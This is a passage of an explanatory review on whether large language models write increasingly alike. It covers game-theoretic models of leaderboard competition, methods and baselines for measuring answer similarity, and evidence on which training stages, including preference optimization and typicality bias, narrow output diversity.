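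The model also assumes that users can pick a different AI model for every task. Donahue and Raghavan note that specialization may not help people who can consider only a few models. Someone who uses one chatbot for everything may be better off with an all-rounder.

### Where standing out pays

People who publish what they write with AI also compete, and they often gain by being different. Raghavan models this as a game in which several people each use a model to produce one item, such as an advertisement or a story. People who produce the same kind of item split the value of that kind.

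In Raghavan's simplest example, two producers each choose between two kinds of item, worth 3 and 2. A producer with no competitor would always make the kind worth 3. If both make it, they split the value and get 1.5 each, so either could get 2 by switching to the other kind. At equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, each makes the more valuable kind 80% of the time. Raghavan proves that diversity never falls, and usually rises, as more producers enter or as the penalty for similarity grows. But diversity still tends to fall short of what would be best for everyone together, which in the example is a split of 60% to 40%.

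Raghavan tested the prediction with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish that starts with S, and lose out if someone else gives the same answer. The players used six small models from 2024 and could adjust how random the models' word choices were. Llama 3.1 was the best choice for a single player, with 92% valid answers against 68% for Phi-3.5. When there were many players, most did better with Phi-3.5, because its less obvious answers were more often valid. A developer can thus win users with a model that works well when many people compete, even if it looks worse on its own. Raghavan suggests that a developer could also win users with a linguistic style that most people don't want, as long as existing models neglect those who do.

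This pressure exists only where similarity harms the writer. In Raghavan's example, teachers who use AI to write homework problems have no reason to avoid resembling each other until some of them put solutions online. The same goes for a condolence letter, whose reader will probably never see the thousands of others like it. Job applicants do have a reason to differ, since recruiters already complain that AI-written résumés look the same. But applicants may not know what their rivals submit, while the players in Raghavan's model know how much each item is worth and how others behave.

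More competition doesn't guarantee more variety among the models that people use. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, add platforms, such as design apps or office software, that choose a model and offer it to their users. In one example there are two platforms and two equally large groups of users, who rate the available models like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
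|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Group B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Users go to the platform whose model they like best, and each platform earns its share of users multiplied by their rating. At first, one platform offers model 1 and the other offers model 2. Group A rates its model 0.90 and group B rates its model 0.80, an average of 0.85. Then a developer releases model 3, which the first platform prefers to model 1. The second platform could keep model 2 and earn 0.40 from group B alone. If it switches to model 3 too, it gets half of both groups and earns 0.42. Both platforms end up with model 3, and users' average rating falls to 0.84 because group B loses 0.03 while group A gains only 0.01.

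In an experiment with five image generators, Wei and colleagues found that adding a generator increased diversity only if it was distinct enough from the others. Adding a strong generator that resembled an existing leader reduced diversity. Adding platforms generally increased it. The generators produced small pictures of things like cats and trucks, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is only weak evidence about prose.

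### What decides between copying and difference

Across these models, the following conditions tip the balance:

| Condition | Copying pays more when | Difference pays more when |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Users judge two answers at a time | Users weigh many models and keep a favorite |
| Tastes | One group is a large majority | Several groups are of similar size |
| Developers' strengths | They are much the same | Each is better at something else |
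| Developers' goal | The highest average winrate | First place in some category, or high value for some users |
| Similar texts | They cost the writer nothing | They cost the writer readers or customers |

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who all maximize winrate but may differ in how much ability they get for a given investment. If these returns are similar, the developers can end up with similar strengths and weaknesses. If there are two skills and each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in one of them, each can do best by investing only in the skill where it has the advantage. Different strengths don't always prevent copying, however. In another example, where the leaderboard gives one skill 65% of the weight, two very different developers end up with the skills in almost the same proportions.

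Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Overall performance converged from July 2024, with the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrinking by 53% and the gap between the leader and the 50th by 66%. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged. If a model was 10 points further behind in a category, its successor gained about 4.8 points more in that category.

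But the developers' profiles did not all become alike. Raman and colleagues subtracted each developer's general strength and each category's average, then compared what remained. The remaining profiles were about as similar as they would be if the category scores had been shuffled among developers. Some differences persisted, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing, although specialization has weakened after an earlier rise. These results count against the simple view that a shared ranking makes all models interchangeable. They don't show what effect leaderboards had, because nobody can observe the same developers without them.

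It is also weak evidence about style. Two models with different strengths in mathematics and creative writing could both use a lot of lists. Differences in ability probably last because they are hard to remove, whereas style is easy to change. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, an AI agent made its model's answers several times longer within three days. If any developer can adopt the winning style that easily, having different strengths will do little to prevent copying.

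Developers' goals may give them more reason to differ. Hays and colleagues point out that companies often release models with no chance of leading the overall ranking, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with models whose weights anyone can download. They explain this by assuming that developers want to be first in some class, such as downloadable, cheap or fast models. That goal gives developers a reason to differ in size and price, but it would give them a reason to differ in style only if a model with a minority style could come first in some class.

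It is harder to establish how many models people compare, which matters because a developer that caters to a minority taste can't win over people who never try its model. Raman and colleagues found that usage spread out between January 2025 and August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. The "effective number" of developers, which gives more weight to those with a large share of usage, grew 2.7-fold. That is closer to the market in which the prose model survives than to a pairwise vote. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service built for switching between models, and some let it pick a model for them.

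## Measure how alike the models' answers are

Shared rankings could push models together or apart, so incentives alone can't settle whether models write alike. Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Choose requests that have many good answers.
2. Collect many answers to each request from each model.
3. Compare the answers in content and in form.
4. Set the similarity between models against the similarity within each model and against a baseline, ideally answers that people wrote without AI.
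5. Check that the answers are good as well as different.

Mistakes at any of these steps can make models look more or less alike than they are.

### Choose the requests

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests that several later studies reuse. They began with 37,426 short English messages that people had sent to GPT-4 and had a newer model pick out the 26,070 with more than one good answer. About 58% of these ask for creative content and 15% for ideas. For the main experiment, they used 100 requests that people had checked, including one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

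The choice of request can make models' answers look more alike than they usually are. Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics, including love, food and the internet. On average, a model's metaphors about time were more alike than its metaphors about any other topic.

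Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change how alike the answers are. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category, such as trees or tools, in a single word. For "a gemstone", 30% of the answers were "diamond". When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead, 88% of the answers were "diamond".

People can also ask for something original, but this helps only partly. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. When Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian.

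### Collect many answers from each model

Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They set the temperature to 1. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and a setting of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At each step, they excluded the least likely words, which together make up about a tenth of the probability.

One answer per model isn't enough to tell whether models are growing more alike or each is growing more repetitive. Suppose two models both compare time to a river 60% of the time and to a weaver 40% of the time. One answer from each will differ 48% of the time. A year later, both choose a river 80% of the time and a weaver 20%, so their answers differ 32% of the time. The measured distance between the models has fallen by a third, even though their habits were identical in both years. Collecting several answers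 per model would reveal that each had grown more repetitive, because the rate at which two answers from the same model differ would also have fallen from 48% to 32%.

When Parikh repeated the census at a temperature of 0, which should make a model give the same answer nearly every time, the answers of 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. Reasoning before answering made models' answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 cases where Parikh could switch it off. Qiu and colleagues switched reasoning off in the models that offered a choice, so their results may understate how alike those models' answers are in ordinary use.

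### Compare the ideas

Jiang and colleagues found a great deal of repetition when they measured embedding similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was highest between DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Some answers also shared wording. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Two models gave exactly the same motto for the self-help page, but both were versions of Qwen, so this is only weak evidence that models from different developers give similar answers.

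Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. Those 50 came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. The models therefore overlapped but were far from interchangeable.

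Average similarity doesn't show whether most answers share one idea or split among several. To check the two clusters of time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read the answers from 43 of the original study's models and note what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 90% of the answers, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%. The models had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. This is more repetitive than two equal clusters would be, but the models already produce alternatives occasionally.

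### Find a fair baseline

For comparison with their similarity scores, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. These pairs usually answer different requests, and the current version of the paper notes that they are not a matched baseline. Two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs that express different ideas, a much smaller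 gap than with random pairs, of which about one in 2,000 scores that high.

That baseline is fairer, but it still isn't based on human answers. People would sometimes choose the same idea independently, which would make their answers more alike than these pairs, but they would also vary more in style, which would have the opposite effect. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

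The one-word answers Parikh collected from models are easier to compare with people's. A 2004 survey asked American students to list members of various categories, and Parikh compared their first answers with the models' answers in 20 of those categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students'. Asked for a tree, models answered oak 95% of the time, compared with 31% for students. Two answers picked at random would both be oak about 90% of the time for models and 10% of the time for students.

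The comparison isn't a matched experiment, because the students listed as many examples as they could. The shared categories also tend to have obvious favorites. People were much more uniform than the models in one category, countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models did so in two of 820 answers. Pooling eight answers from each model also mixes a model's repetition of its own answers with agreement between models, so Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in 14 of the categories. The top answer still received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the students'.

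This is good evidence that models agree more than people do on simple choices, since exact matching needs no embeddings and length can't distort it. The instruction to use one word didn't cause the agreement about trees, because 95% of the answers still named oak first without it. But naming a tree is very different from writing a letter, and the census doesn't measure tone, sentence structure or how an argument develops.

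### Compare form as well as content

Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures to cover both. They took 279 requests from Infinity-Chat, removed instructions about style and format, and collected at least 30 usable answers to each from 18 models. For every measure, they calculated three average distances: between answers to the same request from one model ($D_{\text{intra}}$), between answers to the same request from different models ($D_{\text{inter}}$), and between random pairs from the whole collection ($D_{\text{random}}$). They combined these into a normalized similarity:

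$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

A value of 1 means that two models' answers are no further apart than two answers from the same model. A value of 0 means that they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings,

$$N = \frac{0.895 - 0.176}{0.895 - 0.101} = 0.91$$

Another measure records whether an answer begins with a stock phrase such as "That's a great question". The distance is the share of pairs in which one answer has such an opening and the other doesn't:

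$$N = \frac{0.357 - 0.324}{0.357 - 0.068} = 0.11$$

Here are those two measures alongside three others:

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Best match for each sentence, by embedding | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.80 |
| Whether the answer has a list | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.70 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
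| Whether the answer has a stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.11 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. That fits the table, but *N* depends heavily on the random pairs. Answers to different requests have very different embeddings, which makes any difference between models look small by comparison. Without the random pairs, the models seem less alike, since answers from different models are 74% farther apart than answers from the same model.

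Stock openings have the opposite problem, because they depend much more on a model's habits than on the request, and a random pair nearly always comes from two different models. If the request made no difference, $D_{\text{random}}$ would be almost the same as $D_{\text{inter}}$, and *N* would be about 0 even if the models' habits differed only slightly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are a poor upper limit for such measures and advise using *N* only as a relative ranking. The raw distances are easier to interpret. Two answers from the same model differ on a stock opening 7% of the time, compared with 32% for two answers from different models.

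### Check that the answers are good

A model that wrote nonsense would score well on most measures of variety. Qiu and colleagues had a language model discard answers that were off topic or unfinished, or that contained stray technical text. These were usually less than 4% of the total. This filter removes junk but doesn't show whether the unusual answers are as good as the common ones.

Developers often use reward models or AI judges to compare the quality of answers, and Jiang and colleagues tested how well these match people's opinions. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and collected 25 judgments on which answer was better in each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about the pairs. They then compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The automated scores matched the human averages less well when answers were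 similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

Part of that drop in correlation would occur even with a good judge, because nearly equal ratings leave little variation to predict and disagreement between people makes their average rating less certain. Still, if people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one much higher, training on that score will push a language model towards that answer and away from the other. Jiang and colleagues did not train any models to see how much variety this removes.

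### Compare two studies of the trend

Models may have been alike from the start, so the claim about competition needs evidence that they have become more alike. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Patel, Crossman and colleagues, in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that different providers' models were becoming more alike, while Qiu and colleagues found that they were not.

| | Patel and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
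|---|---|---|
| Models compared over time | 68 from 12 providers, open and closed | 15 from five open families, nearly all small |
| Releases | March 2023 to July 2026 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Answers per model and request | 1 | At least 30 |
| Measures | One embedding distance | 25, covering content and form |
| Change between models | Distance fell on both sets of requests | Distance rose on 14 measures and fell on 7 |

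Patel and colleagues used the 100 Infinity-Chat requests and the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date and measured the average distance between models from different providers within each group. On the Alternate Uses Task, this distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On Infinity-Chat, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

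A straight line fitted to the results falls by 0.0139 per group for the Alternate Uses Task and 0.0017 for Infinity-Chat, or by 0.11 and 0.013 over the eight steps from the first group to the last. Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the line fell every time. The decline therefore doesn't depend on a few particular models, though it is small for the everyday requests in Infinity-Chat.

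Qiu and colleagues compared one model from each family in each year. The distance between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. Between models, it changed significantly on 21 and rose on 14. The following are some of the changes between models:

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
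| Best match for each sentence | +9.6% |
| Shared word sequences | +1.2% |
| Whether the answer has a list | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Whether the answer has a stock closing | +169.0% |

Both studies compared whole-answer embeddings, the only kind of measure they shared, and found that those from different models had moved closer together. Qiu and colleagues found a larger percentage change than Patel and colleagues found on Infinity-Chat. Most of the disagreement comes from Qiu and colleagues' other measures. Two models' answers might have similar embeddings because both advise giving a teacher a personal present, even though one suggests a plant in two sentences and the other a framed photograph in two pages.

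The count of 14 measures against 7 shouldn't be treated as a score, because several measures overlap and a change of 1.2% counts as much as one of 169%. Qiu and colleagues tested whether each change would hold for other requests, but not for other models. They had only five models per year, so one developer's change of habit could alter a result. Patel and colleagues did the reverse, varying the models but not the requests, and the larger decline they found is based on only ten everyday objects.

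The two studies also cover different models. Patel and colleagues included large commercial models, while Qiu and colleagues' trend covers only models with downloadable weights, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Large commercial models could be converging while small open ones are not, but neither study tests this directly.

Patel and colleagues used one answer per model, so their result could have another explanation. Qiu and colleagues found that models repeat themselves more than they used to. As in the river and weaver example, this repetition could reduce the distance between single answers even if the models' preferred ideas were no closer than before.

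### Check whether length explains the trend

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that use embeddings to measure uniformity and list Patel and colleagues' study among those whose results could be distorted by changes in text length. Patel and colleagues did not adjust for length. This may especially affect their result on the Alternate Uses Task, because they turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding. Longer lists from newer models could explain some of the decline.

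Some embedding models are much less sensitive to text length than others. In Liu and Shu's test on shortened Reddit comments, average similarity rose from 0.45 at ten words to 0.61 at 150 with one model built for comparing sentences, but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with another. They did not test the embedding model that Patel and colleagues used, so their results show only that length could have skewed Patel and colleagues' measurements.

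They also offer an easy way to check whether length alone can produce a trend. A researcher replaces each text with a random one of about the same length and recalculates the trend. If the trend remains, length alone can produce it. In an earlier study of political forums on Reddit, Liu had found that conservatives' comments grew more alike after 2022 while liberals' changed far less. Random comments of the same lengths reproduced 81% of that difference. For AI models, the replacement should be an answer to the same request from a model with any release date. This keeps the topic the same and randomizes only the period.

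A common correction, subtracting the average embedding from every text and rescaling the results to the same size, can introduce a new error. When Liu and Shu did this to stories from an experiment, a real increase in similarity turned into an apparent decrease. They recommend comparing texts of similar length instead and reporting results from several embedding models.

Some of the divergence that Qiu and colleagues found could also come from length, because the gap in length between different models' answers grew by 31.5%. A two-sentence answer can't match every point in a two-page one, so sentence matching will show a larger distance even if the long answer agrees with everything in the short one. Comparing answers of similar length would show whether the details have really diverged.

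Parikh's census avoids the problem, since every answer is one word. It scores each answer by how surprising it is given all the other models' answers. If other models gave an answer $c$ times among $n$ answers, and the category has $v$ distinct answers, the score is

$$s = -\log_2 \frac{c + 1}{n + v}$$

An answer scores 1 if about half of the other models' answers match it, and 3 if about an eighth do. Models' average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

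Among 58 models from six major developers, later releases had somewhat lower scores, with a correlation of −0.27 between score and order of release. But that order mixes small, fast models with flagships. When Parikh compared models only within each group, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Qwen models became more conventional, while several recent Claude models moved away from the consensus. The census therefore doesn't confirm that models are converging in general, at least in simple choices.

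### What the similarity says about leaderboards

Different models often give the same main idea, and their one-word choices are more uniform than people's. Embeddings of different models' whole answers have also moved somewhat closer together in both trend studies, though changes in length may explain part of this. Models still differ in wording, length and conversational habits, and some of those differences are growing among small open models. For full-length prose, nobody has yet shown how much more alike models are than people answering the same requests.

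Changes in the form of models' answers give mixed evidence that leaderboards make them more alike. Arena's voters tended to favor lists and longer answers. If developers were all optimizing for those votes, we would expect their models to converge on both. Qiu and colleagues found that models increasingly agree on whether to use a list, but that their answers have become less similar in length.

Neither trend study isolates the effect of leaderboards. Newer models also differ from older ones in training data, size and methods, and some developers train their models on other models' output. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and text written by other models as possible causes of the similarity between different developers' models. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar models that were and were not trained for a ranking, or at least copies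 of the same model from before and after each stage of training.

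## Locate the stage of training that narrows the answers

If optimizing for leaderboards makes models repetitive, their answers should lose variety mainly during preference training. Researchers can check this by giving the same requests to versions of one model saved after each training stage. Few developers publish those versions, so much of the evidence comes from two open model families, Olmo and Tülu, both from the Allen Institute for AI.

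This comparison can show when variety disappears but not why. Each stage brings new data as well as a new training method, and it starts from the model the previous stage produced. Suppose two stages each remove 60% of whatever variety remains. The first reduces it from 100 to 40 and the second from 40 to 16, so the first seems far more harmful even though both remove the same proportion. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the result changes.

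### Why researchers suspected preference training

Early studies pointed to alignment, the field's name for the training that turns a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant. Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that training on human preferences left models less varied than instruction tuning did. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found the same order in book reviews. They had models review 742 books several times each, then counted the books whose reviews were almost entirely positive:

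| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, pretrained only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, instruction-tuned from Llama 2 | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, preference-optimized | 82.1% |

Preference optimization seems to narrow the answers most here, but different teams trained Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat on different data, so the last two rows aren't successive stages of one model. Vicuna, which had no preference optimization, already shows much of the change.

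*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of models. Both models in each pair came from the same pretrained model, but only one had gone through preference training. The researchers asked the models, for example, which color they associated with each of 199 words, and used personas or higher temperatures to simulate different people. No model's answers came close to the variety of human answers, and the preference-trained models' answers generally varied less than their partners'. In four of the five pairs, though, the preferences came from AI judges, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of human votes.

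Some of the lost variety was probably bad answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues collected ten answers per request from Llama 3 before and after alignment in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2026). The number of distinct answers fell from 8.1 to 2.6, but the average quality score from a reward model rose from 1.3 to 7.6.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

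Preference optimization rewards a model for answers that people like and penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to a request, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, $r(y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training tries to make the average of this quantity as high as possible:

$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

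At the best solution, the quantity is the same for every answer, because otherwise the model could gain by shifting some probability from one answer to another. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so the method doesn't narrow a choice that raters are indifferent about. But it can greatly magnify a slight preference. Suppose a model compares time to a river 60% of the time and to a weaver 40% of the time, and voters choose the river in 52.5% of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. If $\beta$ is also 0.1, the odds of the model choosing the river rise by a factor of $e$, from 1.5 to 4.1, so it uses that comparison 80% of the time.

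Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also have a general preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the logarithm of its probability under the pretrained model. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, the reward becomes

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

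Substituting this into the solution turns the bias into an exponent:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3. If the river and weaver answers are equally good, cubing 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.216 and 0.064, so the 60/40 split becomes about 77/23.

Typicality bias also makes different models more alike when pretraining has given them the same favorites, but it can make them less alike when it hasn't. Two models that both prefer the river 60/40 give different answers 48% of the time, and sharpening both to 77/23 reduces that to 35%. If one model instead prefers the weaver 60/40, the same sharpening raises the rate from 52% to 65%.

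To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model measured typicality. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful, instead of 50%. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs.

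The bias looks real, but its cause is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a pretrained model may assign higher probability to clear writing. The four other datasets did not match answers for correctness, and in one of them a language model supplied the judgments.

The estimates of $\alpha$ also can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the per-token scale is 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, which would barely change a 60/40 split. The exponent would be larger for short answers or a weaker penalty. The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the effect, but not an exponent as large as 3.

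*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would preserve a bias that most of them share, so collecting more votes wouldn't remove it. But the paper also notes that narrowing isn't guaranteed, since with some models and datasets the output is more varied than the human answers it should match.

Preference training also doesn't erase the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. People rated the variety of the jokes at 3.01 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time. A plain request for several jokes scored 2.93, so asking for probabilities added little in this case. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions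 They Can Describe* (2026) documents a similar gap between the answers models can describe and the ones they give. When models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, they picked the same one in more than 94% of attempts.

### When the variety disappears

Zhang and colleagues' own comparison of training stages shows that typicality bias in preference data can't fully explain why answers narrow. They had a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model continue poems after each stage of training, and measured variety as one minus the average embedding similarity. Variety fell from 45.4% after pretraining to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference optimization. About 70% of the drop came before the model had trained on any preference data.

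In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn which answers to favor during pretraining, and that later stages only reveal or strengthen those preferences. They gave 100 Infinity-Chat requests to two Olmo and two Tülu models, 50 times each. The answers' average similarity was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after instruction tuning, and ended at between 0.81 and 0.84 after the final stage. Nearly the same requests produced the most uniform answers at both points.

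They call the later increase modest, which is fair for Olmo but less so for Tülu. The smaller Tülu model's similarity score rose from 0.71 to 0.80 during preference optimization. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. If that figure also holds for these requests, most of the Tülu model's similarity above that baseline appeared after instruction tuning.

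Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, programming and contested questions. One version, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers, while another, Instruct, answers directly. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety each gained or lost at each stage, in percentage points:

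| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference optimization | Final reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Since a later stage has less variety to remove, it is useful to express its effect as a share of what instruction tuning had left. Calculated from the three studies' figures, preference optimization removed these shares:

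| Study | Model | Share of remaining variety removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tülu, 70 billion parameters | 48% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Tülu, 8 and 70 billion | 33% and 32% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion | 15% and 13% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | 37% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | 11% |

The shares vary a lot, even for Olmo 3 models of the same size, partly because the studies used different requests, temperatures and embedding models. Still, preference optimization narrowed the answers of each of these models on average, sometimes by a third or more. Changes in length probably don't explain this. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared answers of similar length from an earlier Olmo model, without using embeddings, and found that variety still fell at every stage. Results on instruction tuning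 are less consistent. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and only preference optimization reduced it.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that as Think went through training, the vocabulary of its stories became more varied while their meanings became more alike. Among 16 stories written for the same prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model rated the new stories above the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so a developer who looked only at winrate would have considered the training a great success.

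All these figures describe repetition within one model. The best stage-by-stage evidence on similarity between models comes from Qiu and colleagues, who compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3. The embedding distance between the two families' answers fell from 0.252 after instruction tuning to 0.172 after preference optimization, a drop of about a third, and then to 0.164 after the last stage. The models' individual sentences and wording also became more alike, but their use of headers and stock openings and closings grew further apart.

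We would expect this if preference training pulled different models towards the same content. But the two families come from the same institute, which may have used similar data and methods for both. Some of the drop could also come from each model repeating itself more. Comparing models from two unrelated developers would be more convincing.

### Whether pretraining already chose the favorites

To test what instruction tuning can teach, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The 30 metaphors taught the model only the form of the answer, but its answers on most of the topics still clearly favored certain metaphors, such as time as a river and doubt as a shadow.

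They then repeated the training with one additional metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favorite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the comparison that had ranked sixth, that one appeared in only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors, such as one comparing time to a sandwich, had no effect. A single example can therefore strengthen a habit the model already has, but doesn't create a new one if the example is strange.

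Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own follow-up weakens that conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich when they repeated it five to seven times, which is still less than 1% of the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a larger case, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a story cliché about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

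Fortier and colleagues also tested three pretrained models. When the prompt was only the start of a metaphor about time, the models compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, the answers became much more uniform. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo compared it to a thief in 85% and Alibaba's Qwen did so in 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

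This is the strongest evidence that models can share favorites before anyone trains them on preferences. But later training seems to have changed Olmo's favorite, not merely revealed it. Olmo most often chose a thief in this test, whereas every sample metaphor about time that Fortier and colleagues print from the later Olmo and Tülu versions uses a river, which is most other models' favorite. The prompts differed, though, and the samples are few.

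The most common answers also depend on the prompt. When the prompt contained three well-known metaphors about other topics, 99% of a pretrained model's metaphors about time used a river or a thief. When it contained three less conventional ones, only 29% did, and the rest used 26 other comparisons. Pretraining seems to make several patterns of answers possible, and the prompt or further training helps determine which one people see.

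### How preferences can enter through other stages

The two Olmo versions suggest that instruction data matters a lot. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples from two other models, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the instruction-tuned version of Think and trained on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. It regained a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader data, but they acknowledge that any retraining of a collapsed model might have restored some variety. The two versions also aren't independent, since Instruct began as Think. Both ended with about a third of the original variety, so the broader data mostly delayed the narrowing.

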